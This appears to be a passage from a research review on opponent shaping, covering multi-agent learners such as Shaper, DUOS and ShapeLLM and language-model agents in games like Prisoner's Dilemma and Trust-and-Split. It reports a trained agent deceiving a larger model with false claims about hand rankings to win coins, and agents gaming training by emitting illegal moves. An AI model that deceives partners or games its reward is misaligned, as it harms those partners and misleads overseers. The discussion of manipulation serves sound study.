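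A single Shaper among naive learners usually raised total welfare more than a single LOLA agent did. The benefit shrank as the number of players grew, until neither method led to better outcomes than naive learning. Shaper exploited its opponents in every three-player game but had mixed success in larger groups.

One likely reason is that a shaper's single action affects everyone, so it can't reward one learner separately. Suppose a shaper in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with a probability equal to the share of other players who cooperated in the last round. With three players, one learner's cooperation raises that probability by a half, which gains the learner 1 point, exactly what it loses by cooperating. With five players, it gains only half a point. A shaper that cooperates only if everyone else did gives each learner a strong incentive to cooperate, but only when all the other learners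 already do.

The share of players who must cooperate matters, as well as the number of players. In the Tragedy of the Commons, both the four-player and five-player versions needed three cooperators. Players choosing at random reach that number 31% of the time in a group of four and 50% of the time in a group of five, so the larger group had more chances to discover the benefits of cooperating.

Adding more Shapers raised welfare in Snowdrift, because the Shapers could leave the work to a naive learner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, welfare was highest when about a third of the players were Shapers, and fell when Shapers were the majority and exploited the remaining learners too heavily. In the Tragedy of the Commons and the Stag Hunt, extra Shapers generally didn't help.

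The one exception in the last two games came with three players, when two Shapers coordinated successfully, one by cooperating and the other by defecting. In the Tragedy of the Commons, if the naive learner also cooperated, the cooperating Shaper would earn 2 and the defecting one 5. The Shapers may have reached this unequal arrangement by shaping each other, but the training procedure could also explain it. Souly and colleagues evolved Shapers in fixed groups and bred each new generation from the most successful groups. Two Shapers together earn 7 when one defects and 4 when both cooperate, so selection by group could favour this arrangement even though one member does badly. Shapers trained independently, each for its own payoff, might not learn it.

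## Language models as shapers and as learners

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and on its context, the text it has received so far. Another agent can therefore change the model's behaviour in two ways. During a conversation, the agent's moves and messages enter the context, and the model can respond to them while its weights stay the same. Weis and colleagues' small networks adapted this way within a single game. If somebody later trains the model on the conversation, the weights change too, and the effect carries over to new conversations.

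*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* tests shaping through an opponent's weights, using opponents that train between games. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tests influence through both weights and context. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) study ready-made models with fixed weights, so only the context can influence them.

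### Memory written as text

Earlier shaping methods don't transfer easily to language models. LOLA uses second derivatives, which are noisy, and M-FOS needs separate inner and outer agents. Khan and colleagues' Shaper stores its memory of earlier episodes in the internal state of a recurrent network, and transformers, the networks behind most language models, have no such state.

ShapeLLM, the method in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, puts this memory into the prompt. Before each move, the shaper reads the rules, the last round's moves and a running count of earlier outcomes, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". The counts continue across episodes and keep the prompt short, but they don't record the order of events. An opponent that switched from cooperation to defection can leave the same counts as one that switched the other way.

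Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model from 2024, and each move was a single token. Training repeated the following trial:

1. The two agents play 20 rounds in each of five parallel games.
2. The opponent updates its weights with PPO, using those 100 rounds.
3. They repeat both steps until they have played five episodes.
4. The shaper updates its own weights to increase its total reward over the whole trial.

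After training, each pair played 100 more games. The table gives average rewards per round.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

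With Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the shaper earned almost the maximum by defecting against an opponent that kept cooperating. The opponent could have earned at least 1 by always defecting, so this isn't extortion in Press and Dyson's sense, where the extorted player does best by cooperating. The opponent probably kept cooperating because it had almost stopped trying defection and so had little chance to learn that defecting earned more. The final scores don't show whether it would have recovered with more training.

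The shaper's learning rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken was also a tenth of its opponent's. As we saw with extortion, a player can gain simply by adapting less than its opponent. The researchers didn't test two naive learners with unequal rates, so we can't tell how much the lower rate contributed to the shaper's results. A lower rate can't explain the result in matching pennies, where the shaper had the higher one.

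The researchers tested whether the extra information in the prompt was enough by showing a naive learner the counts for the current episode. It did no better than usual in the Prisoner's Dilemma or matching pennies. In Chicken, it reached its preferred outcome in 80% of runs, but when the researchers changed the letters used to label the opponent's two actions, it always ended up with the worse outcome. The new labels had changed how the opponent played at the start. ShapeLLM exploited opponents with a range of starting policies, although the researchers tuned its training settings separately for different games and opponents.

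The Stag Hunt result is good evidence that shaping can help both players. Each player gets a reward of 4 if they hunt a stag together, but a player who tries it alone gets nothing, and 90% of naive pairs settled for hunting hares, with a reward of 1 each. With a shaper, every run ended with the players hunting stag together. The cooperative Prisoner's Dilemma is weaker evidence, because the researchers raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, which left it no reason to exploit a cooperator. With the ordinary rewards, the shaper exploited the other player.

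The opponent's updates used only data from games with the shaper. A company that trains a model on conversations with many users would dilute any one user's influence, much as a large batch did in the analysis by Meulemans and colleagues.

### Ordinary training makes the models greedy

Piche and colleagues tested whether the human norms that language models have already learned keep them from mutual defection. They trained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, released in 2024 and 2025. Each model played against itself and learned from its own rewards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, all of them started out partly cooperative and drifted to defection.

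The same happened in a negotiation game called Trust-and-Split. In each of ten rounds, two agents divide ten coins. Each holds a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and a coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each agent sends one message and then states how many coins it wants. If their demands total more than ten, they receive coins in proportion to their demands. Each agent earns an average of 50 per round if the one with the winning hand always gets all the coins, but only 27.5 if both always demand all ten. The trained agents described their hands honestly and then demanded every coin.

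Piche and colleagues also trained a Qwen 2.5 7B agent against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model from 2025, whose weights were frozen and whose reasoning effort was set to low. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and asked for fewer coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result. These experiments show that an agent can influence a frozen model through its context, but the frozen model need not have learned anything from earlier rounds, because the same false claim could work afresh in each round.

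### One score for a whole conversation

Suppose a ten-round conversation earns an agent 30 points more than comparable conversations. If training gives the whole conversation one score, every message gets the same credit, whether it's an honest message in round 1 that made the partner more generous or a blunder in round 6. With enough conversations, training can separate the two, because blunders also turn up in conversations that go badly. But if the partner changes only when its weights are updated after the conversation, the score doesn't include the benefit of the honest message.

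ShapeLLM addresses the second problem by extending the return over five episodes, so the shaper can get credit for what the opponent does after an update. Long-range credit is still difficult because, with the published settings, a reward 20 rounds later counts directly at only about 36% of its value (0.95²⁰). The rest has to come from a learned estimate of future returns, which was hard to train. With the default settings, some agents learned to produce illegal moves, apparently because this made their returns easier to predict.

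Piche and colleagues instead adapt Advantage Alignment, which changes the credit for each turn according to how the turn affects the opponent and how the game has gone for the agent so far. To calculate it, they play K complete games with the same random hands. The agent's advantage in turn t of game k is

Aₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ = Gₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ − (1/(K − 1)) · Σ_{m≠k} Gₜ⁽ᵐ⁾,

where Gₜ is its discounted return from that turn to the end of the game. This advantage leaves out the rewards from earlier turns, and calculating it doesn't require a critic. They calculate the opponent's advantage in the same way, so training requires both players' rewards, though the finished agent doesn't.

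This credit is still imprecise. By turn 6, the K games have different histories, so a routine message in a game that began well can get more credit than it deserves. Every token within a turn also gets the same credit, regardless of which sentence influenced the partner.

If β, the weight on the opponent's part of the signal, was too large, agents could gain from that part by making their own advantages negative. When the agent's past advantages and the opponent's current advantage are both negative, their product is positive, so the update can reinforce play that is bad for both.

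Each agent also played about half its training games against earlier versions of itself. The table shows average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split for Qwen 2.5 7B agents, over eight runs.

| Training | Against a copy | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own rewards (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both agents' rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

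Agents trained on summed rewards cooperated almost perfectly with each other but were easy to exploit. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated somewhat less but lost little against greedy agents. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy play, which the average doesn't show. If those two earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46.

Without the extra term, the agents became greedy in all three test runs of each game, even though they still met older versions of themselves. Weis and colleagues had found that varied opponents were enough for ordinary learners to cooperate, but their opponents included randomly drawn policies, which probably differ more than successive versions of one agent.

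The best evidence of shaping comes from a test in which the Advantage Alignment agent's weights stayed fixed while a new agent trained against it, using the new agent's own rewards. The new agent learned to cooperate, whereas the same kind of learner had learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B. The fixed agent's policy evidently made cooperation the more rewarding strategy to learn.

The method may not carry over easily to other models. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo 3 7B, without tuning them for that model, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

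### Do ready-made models respond?

Shaping requires an opponent that adapts. A deployed model with fixed weights can adapt only through its context, so how far it can be shaped depends on how much it responds to what other players do.

Tewolde and colleagues tested GPT-4o (its May 2024 version) and four models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B. They used Gemini both with and without reasoning. Each model received instructions to maximise its own points in four social dilemmas. In one-off games, the newer models nearly always defected. The researchers then added arrangements that can make cooperation rational, and scored the results on a scale from 0 for universal defection to 1 for full cooperation:

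| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| One-off game | 0.07 |
| Repeated game with the same partner | 0.59 |
| New partners with visible records | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 0.70 |
| Binding contracts with payments | 0.80 |

Another model, acting as a judge, searched the models' written reasoning for 15 kinds of justification. The models often cited trust or influence on the other player in repeated games and in games with visible records, but hardly ever in games with mediators or contracts. This makes sense because a binding contract already fixes each action's payoff, leaving less reason to influence later behaviour. Overall, the models cited self-interest and equilibrium reasoning more often than trust or influence.

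Their behaviour was less suited to rewarding cooperation. When partners changed every round, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, raising the chance of another round from 0.7 to 0.9 made little difference. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperation can be an equilibrium whenever that chance is at least 0.5, which is true at both values, so this result isn't evidence of inflexibility.

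Huynh and colleagues found that language models were less sensitive to incentives. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If contributions total less than 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. The group does best by contributing nothing when p is below one half and exactly 120, or 20 each, when p is above one half. Four of the five models contributed about 20 per player at every positive p, and the fifth, Grok 4.20, usually contributed far more. All except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when p was zero, although this could only reduce what they kept.

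This is partly because the prompt never told the models what to aim for. When the researchers stated that only the player's own payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed almost nothing at zero risk. Even with this instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at low risk to the fair share at high risk. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly when asked separately which strategy had the higher payoff, but this didn't change how they played. That is a reason to be cautious about the justifications that Tewolde and colleagues counted.

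The title *Cooperation Without Adaptation* slightly overstates the result, because the models responded to their partners. For every model except Grok, partner type explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions across games with three kinds of scripted partner. Risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%. The table shows how much a model contributed over a whole game with five partners that always gave the same amount. The best response in both columns is 0, because the model can't affect whether the group reaches its target.

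| Model | Partners always give 0 | Partners always give 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

A shaper would have to find out which of these models it was facing, because Claude contributed more when its partners were generous, while GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen contributed less. Qwen and Grok also kept contributing after the outcome was settled, which no expectation about their partners could justify.

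The scripted partners never changed their behaviour during a game, so these differences show that the models react to others, but not that a shaper could gradually teach them a new way of playing. They also don't show how training on these games would change the same models. The evidence on training comes from much smaller models, which changed readily.

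## Testing whether an agent really shapes its opponent

A high score against a learner doesn't prove that an agent shaped it, because the agent may simply play well against whatever the opponent happens to do. In the grid version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Khan and colleagues' Shaper earned 22.44 per episode against a naive learner but 28.61 against a trained Good Shepherd agent, whose policy had no memory and was fixed, so there was no learning to shape.

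The opponent may also be broken, for example because it gets so little reward that it has nothing to learn from. The result may also be luck. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) describes a run in which two LOLA agents learned to cooperate and mostly kept cooperating after the researchers switched them to best-response learning. Four other runs with the same settings but different random seeds failed.

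Khan and colleagues' controls for Shaper and Lee and colleagues' tests of DUOS show how to check for these explanations.

### How DUOS finds an update rule

Most learners follow an update rule written by a researcher, such as the policy gradient. DUOS learns its update rule in advance, then uses it to train a new, randomly initialized policy each time it plays an opponent. Whatever the policy learns during play therefore comes from that rule.

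In the matrix games, the policy gives a probability of cooperating in five situations: the start of a match and each possible outcome of the previous round. After every 20-round match, DUOS updates the policy as follows:

1. For each situation, it calculates how often the situation occurred, how often the opponent then cooperated, and its own average reward.
2. A recurrent network reads these numbers, DUOS's current probabilities and its own payoff table. The network's memory carries over from earlier matches.
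3. The network outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each situation. DUOS adds this to its log-odds of cooperating, ln(p/(1 − p)).
4. It adjusts the policy to fit the new log-odds and plays the next match.

If DUOS cooperates half the time after mutual cooperation, its log-odds there are 0. An output of 1 raises the probability to 73%.

To discover the rule, Lee and colleagues add random noise to the network's outputs and play each lifetime of 100 matches four times from the same starting policies. The update for match k is

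ĝₖ = (Gₖ − bₖ) ∇log π(ỹₖ | Hₖ),

where Gₖ is a weighted sum of the returns from later matches, bₖ is the average of that sum in the other three replays, ỹₖ is the noisy output and Hₖ is the history so far. The gradient runs over the network's weights. This is an ordinary policy gradient in which each "action" is a change to the policy. It rewards changes that pay off many matches later, without differentiating through the opponent's learning.

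In the first stage of training, 40% of the weight goes to games against copies of DUOS and 40% to games against naive learners. The rest goes to opponents that almost always cooperate or almost always defect.

### Freezing the shaper

A researcher can test whether a shaper's changes in behaviour matter by freezing the shaper's policy and replaying the game. Lee and colleagues took the policy that DUOS had reached after 50 matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and used it from the first match against the same naive learner, reset to its original starting policy.

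| | DUOS adapts | DUOS frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's cooperation in the last match | 92.9% | 14.1% |
| DUOS's reward per round in the last match | 4.39 | 1.37 |
| DUOS's reward per round over the lifetime | 3.96 | 1.42 |
| Learner's reward per round over the lifetime | 0.90 | 1.15 |

The difference had the same sign in all five training runs. DUOS's final policy could not have produced the learner's cooperation by itself, so the earlier policies must have contributed.

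But the comparison probably overstates the value of adapting. By the last match, DUOS cooperated in only 16.4% of rounds because it was exploiting a learner that it had already taught to cooperate. In Game X, for example, the best changing policy earned 34.2 over twenty episodes and ended by playing Top. That final policy earns 20 if it is used from the start, while always playing Bottom earns 29. Adaptation therefore looks worth 14.2 points when compared with the frozen final policy, but it is worth only 5.2 when compared with the best fixed policy.

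A fixed policy can also shape. Meulemans and colleagues' frozen LOLA policy still extorted a new naive learner into cooperating. If freezing the shaper doesn't change the result, the next step is to freeze the opponent. In Game X, a row player that always plays Bottom earns 2 per round once the column player has learned to play Right, but 0 if the column player is frozen at Left, so its payoff depends entirely on the column player's learning.

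### Could the opponent have learned at all?

A trained agent can prevent a beginner from learning just by being good at the game. Khan and colleagues found this in the Coin Game, where experienced agents picked up the coins before new learners could reach them. They changed the learners' view so that each agent always saw itself at the centre of the grid. They then checked that a new learner could pick up about as many coins as a competent opponent.

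They also replaced Shaper with a competent agent that was not a shaper. They trained two naive learners together, fixed the policy of one, and trained a new learner against it. If Shaper's advantage came only from experience, the fixed agent should have done about as well as Shaper.

| Agent facing a new naive learner | Coin Game | Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 4.63, −3.35 | 22.44, 21.49 |
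| Trained naive learner | 0.70, −0.30 | 6.33, 6.96 |

Experience alone doesn't explain Shaper's results, but it could explain part of them, because Shaper may be better than a trained naive learner at taking coins from a beginner. A useful further test would be to run Shaper against learners that already know how to move and collect coins. If its advantage disappears, the advantage probably came from depriving beginners of reward.

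The game can also make shaping look more sophisticated than it is. Khan and colleagues erased Shaper's memory between episodes of matching pennies. Its reward fell from 0.5 to 0 per round when episodes lasted two rounds, but stayed at 0.5 when they lasted 100, because Shaper had time to work out the opponent's current policy within each episode. A good score in the longer game doesn't show that an agent remembers how its opponent has been learning.

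### Stopping the opponent's learning

Once an opponent stops learning, teaching it has no further value, so a shaper should switch to its best response. In Game X, if the column player stops learning at Right, the row player should move from Bottom to Top, which earns 3 instead of 2.

Khan and colleagues tried this in the Prisoner's Dilemma by stopping the learner's updates after two episodes. Shaper responded by defecting, whether the learner had been cooperating or defecting when its updates stopped, and averaged −0.8 per round. A comparison agent without memory of earlier episodes kept playing its old shaping strategy and averaged −1.25.

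Two episodes is early in a lifetime of 100, so Shaper had little time to teach the learner anything. The experiment is good evidence that Shaper can detect when an opponent has stopped adapting. Stopping the learner at several later points would show more about how far Shaper had shaped it by each point.

### Unfamiliar learners

A shaper may exploit one learning rate or learning rule in its opponent. As Willi and colleagues note, LOLA assumes a specific rate and rule, and either assumption can be wrong. Researchers should therefore test a finished shaper on learners that were not used in its training. In its robustness experiment, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* instead trains a new shaper for each of the opponent's starting policies.

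DUOS did well against a naive opponent with an unfamiliar learning rate. The opponent in the table above had a step size of 25, while those in training had step sizes of up to 10. Unfamiliar learning rules were harder. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DUOS earned 2.58 per round against a version of LOLA that models its opponent, but only 1.28 against a similar version of POLA, not much more than it would get from mutual defection.

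### Training an exploiter

Testing a shaper on a fixed list of opponents can miss weaknesses that an opponent trained to exploit it would find. Lee and colleagues therefore trained new networks, called exploiters, to earn as much as possible against DUOS. Each exploiter could see DUOS's current policy before choosing its own. The team added these exploiters to DUOS's training opponents, continued training DUOS, and repeated the process six times.

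Exploitability here is the payoff a newly trained exploiter earns against a rule, minus the payoff a simple reference strategy earns against the same rule. In matching pennies, where rewards are 1 or −1, the reference strategy plays heads and tails equally often. Training against exploiters reduced exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144, and it fell in all ten runs. After this training, DUOS also narrowly beat M-FOS and Shaper, both of which it had lost to before.

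In the Prisoner's Dilemma, exploitability fell from 0.106 to 0.078, but only three of five runs improved and the difference could be due to chance. Both figures are lower bounds on exploitability, because a better exploiter might find weaknesses that these networks missed.

### Winning matches and earning rewards

Researchers often rank shapers in tournaments, but the agent that wins the most matches isn't always the one that earns the most points. Suppose one player that always defects and two tit-for-tat players all play each other for 20 rounds, with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Against each tit-for-tat player, the defector gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 19, so it wins 24 to 19. The two tit-for-tat players get 60 each against each other. In total, the defector has 48 points and each tit-for-tat player has 79.

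DUOS had the highest average reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 2.18 per round, although it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. Much of its lead came from exploiting the naive learner. Without the rewards earned against that learner, DUOS averages 1.93 and LOLA averages 1.83. In Stag Hunt, DUOS beat all six opponents but came fifth in average reward, because the only way to beat an opponent is to hunt hare while it hunts stag, and both players earn more by hunting stag together.

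Lee and colleagues ran tournaments in five games and scaled the scores in each so that the best entrant got 1 and the worst got 0. DUOS had the highest average score at 0.815, followed by Shaper at 0.713 and M-FOS at 0.614, although DUOS came first in only one of the five games.

Scores scaled this way depend on which agents take part. When the researchers added Shaper to the Chicken tournament, the naive learner's average reward fell from 1.64 to 1.53, but its scaled score, which is relative to the other agents, rose from 0.196 to 0.868. The rewards for each pairing are therefore more informative than the overall ranking.

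Chicken also shows why researchers should report exploitability alongside rewards. Lee and colleagues applied the rule trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma to Chicken without retraining it. In the tournament without Shaper, that rule earned 1.81, while a rule trained on Chicken earned 2.11 because it gave way to aggressive opponents instead of crashing. But the Chicken-trained rule had an exploitability of 0.885, compared with 0.020 for the other rule, and it came third instead of first because its opponents gained even more.

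An agent's average score can hide a complete failure against one type of partner. Pedersen and Crandall, in *REGAETuning out of Rabbit Holes in Mixed-Motive, Contextual Bandit Problems*, suggest scoring an agent separately with cooperative and uncooperative partners and using the lower score. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma because defectors exploit it completely. One that always defects also gets close to 0 if its cooperative partners retaliate. The lower score measures how well an agent adapts to its partners, but doesn't show whether the agent changed their behavior.

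### Copies of DUOS and the Coin Game

When two copies of DUOS played the Prisoner's Dilemma, both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds overall and in 99.8% by the end. Copies from different training runs behaved similarly, so they had not just learned a convention specific to one run.

Cooperation between copies is weaker evidence of shaping than the result against the naive learner. In training games between copies, Lee and colleagues credited both with the average of their two returns, so training directly rewarded the rule for producing cooperation. The comparison with M-FOS also depended on the choice of training partners. DUOS outscored the tournament version of M-FOS in self-play, but that version had trained only against naive learners. M-FOS agents that also trained against each other cooperated slightly more than DUOS.

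DUOS did not learn to shape in the Coin Game. The game has too many situations to update each separately, so Lee and colleagues gave DUOS a simpler rule. After each episode, the rule multiplies the ordinary policy-gradient step by a number between −1 and 1, which depends on the colour of coin each player last collected. A negative multiplier would make the agent unlearn whatever had just earned it reward. After training, every multiplier was between 0.99 and 1, so the rule was almost identical to an ordinary policy gradient.

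DUOS still came third out of five, and this result counts towards its overall first place. Lee and colleagues found that it had stopped shaping by looking at what the rule did. They could not have learned this from the ranking alone.

### Baselines that could not be reproduced

A new method can look good because its competitors don't work properly. Before the tournaments, Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce published results for the other methods, and wrote down nearly all the pass marks in advance. Several methods failed at least one check:

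- **Advantage Alignment** failed in all six runs. Its authors had not released code for the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt it from LOQA's code.
- **LOQA** passed in one of three runs with the settings in its paper and in none of three with those in its released code.
- **Reciprocator** failed in all eight runs with its published formula but passed in all eight with its released code.
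- **Shaper** fell slightly short in the Prisoner's Dilemma.
- **COALA-PG**, which also had no released code, passed when trained only against naive learners but failed to reproduce the cooperation seen in mixed groups.

The researchers excluded Advantage Alignment and LOQA. They tested COALA-PG only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, using a version of the method trained against naive learners, and it came last. This result is weak evidence about the published method, whose main achievement was cooperation after mixed training.

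These failures are a reason for caution, but they come from one team that was developing a competing method and ran each check only a few times. We can't tell from them whether the original results were fragile or the reconstructions were faulty. Independent replications using the original experiments' code would help settle this.

A reproduction needs controls, because it can pass its test without showing that the agent shaped its opponent. Zhou and colleagues measure shaping in the Coin Game by how often a naive learner collects coins of its own colour. In Lee and colleagues' check, learners facing a Reciprocator did so 61.7% of the time, above the pass mark of 52%, but one of two control pairs without a Reciprocator also passed, at 53.1%.

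### Diagnosing a suspicious result

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The shaper scores well but the opponent barely changes | The shaper exploits the opponent's starting policy | Switch off the opponent's learning from the start |
| Freezing the shaper makes no difference | A fixed policy does the shaping, or there is none | Compare opponents that learn with opponents that don't |
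| The opponent collects almost no reward | The shaper prevents it from learning | Use a competent agent that doesn't shape; try experienced opponents |
| An agent without memory does equally well | The current state reveals past moves, or the game needs no memory | Change the environment; shorten the episodes |
| The shaper keeps teaching after learning stops | It can't tell whether the opponent is adapting | Stop the opponent's updates at several points |
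| The score collapses against a new learner | The shaper depends on one learning rule or rate | Vary both without retraining the shaper |
| Cooperation appears only between copies | The agents share a convention or a training objective | Pair separate training runs and different methods |
| Only a few runs succeed | Luck or sensitive settings | Run more seeds and report every result |
| Rankings change when one entrant joins | The scaling depends on the field | Report both players' rewards for every pairing |

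### When shaping becomes manipulation

Khan and colleagues say in their ethics statement that shaping can be used for good or bad, so showing that an agent shapes its opponent doesn't settle whether the agent should. One way to tell good shaping from bad is to call it manipulative if it lowers the opponent's payoff.

Researchers can measure whether a shaper meets this standard without having to decide whether a neural network has intentions. The language-model shaper in Stag Hunt meets it, because its opponents earned far more than naive learners did with each other. DUOS fails it against the naive learner, which earned 0.90 when it could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting.

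Whether shaping helped the opponent can depend on the comparison. A learner that gives in to an extorter does better than under mutual defection but worse than under mutual cooperation. Researchers who report that shaping "helped" the opponent should therefore state what would have happened without it.

Payoffs also don't show how the influence works. When Shaper took most of the defect tokens in the grid version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the learner ended up better off, but it learned to cooperate partly because it had little chance to try anything else. If someone did this to a person, we would probably want to know whether the person had agreed, even if they ended up better off. And an opponent's payoff leaves out effects on third parties, such as the buyer who paid more when another seller learned to charge more in response to one seller's random prices.

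Conversely, lowering someone's payoff isn't always manipulation. A player that openly defects in every round is a bad partner, but it doesn't mislead anyone.

Another standard is whether the influence would last if the opponent knew what the shaper was doing. A researcher could show the opponent the shaper's whole strategy, give it time to find its best response, and see whether it still behaves the same way. Lu and colleagues did something close to this when they gave an opponent M-FOS's next policy and a thousand learning steps, and the opponent still accepted an unequal deal. That looks more like hard bargaining than manipulation. If the naive learner facing DUOS had known its strategy, it would probably have stopped cooperating, because it could have earned more by always defecting. GPT-OSS-120B would have had no reason to ask for fewer coins if it had known that its partner's claim about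 scissors and rock was false.

Disclosure is too lenient as the only standard, because any threat that works on a fully informed opponent would pass. A careful evaluation would use disclosure to detect strategies that exploit the opponent's mistakes, and payoffs to detect those that leave the opponent with a bad deal. Disclosure is harder to test with people than with learning algorithms, because people can't practise against a strategy a thousand times before they respond. Researchers could instead explain the strategy to some participants but not to others, and compare how the two groups play.
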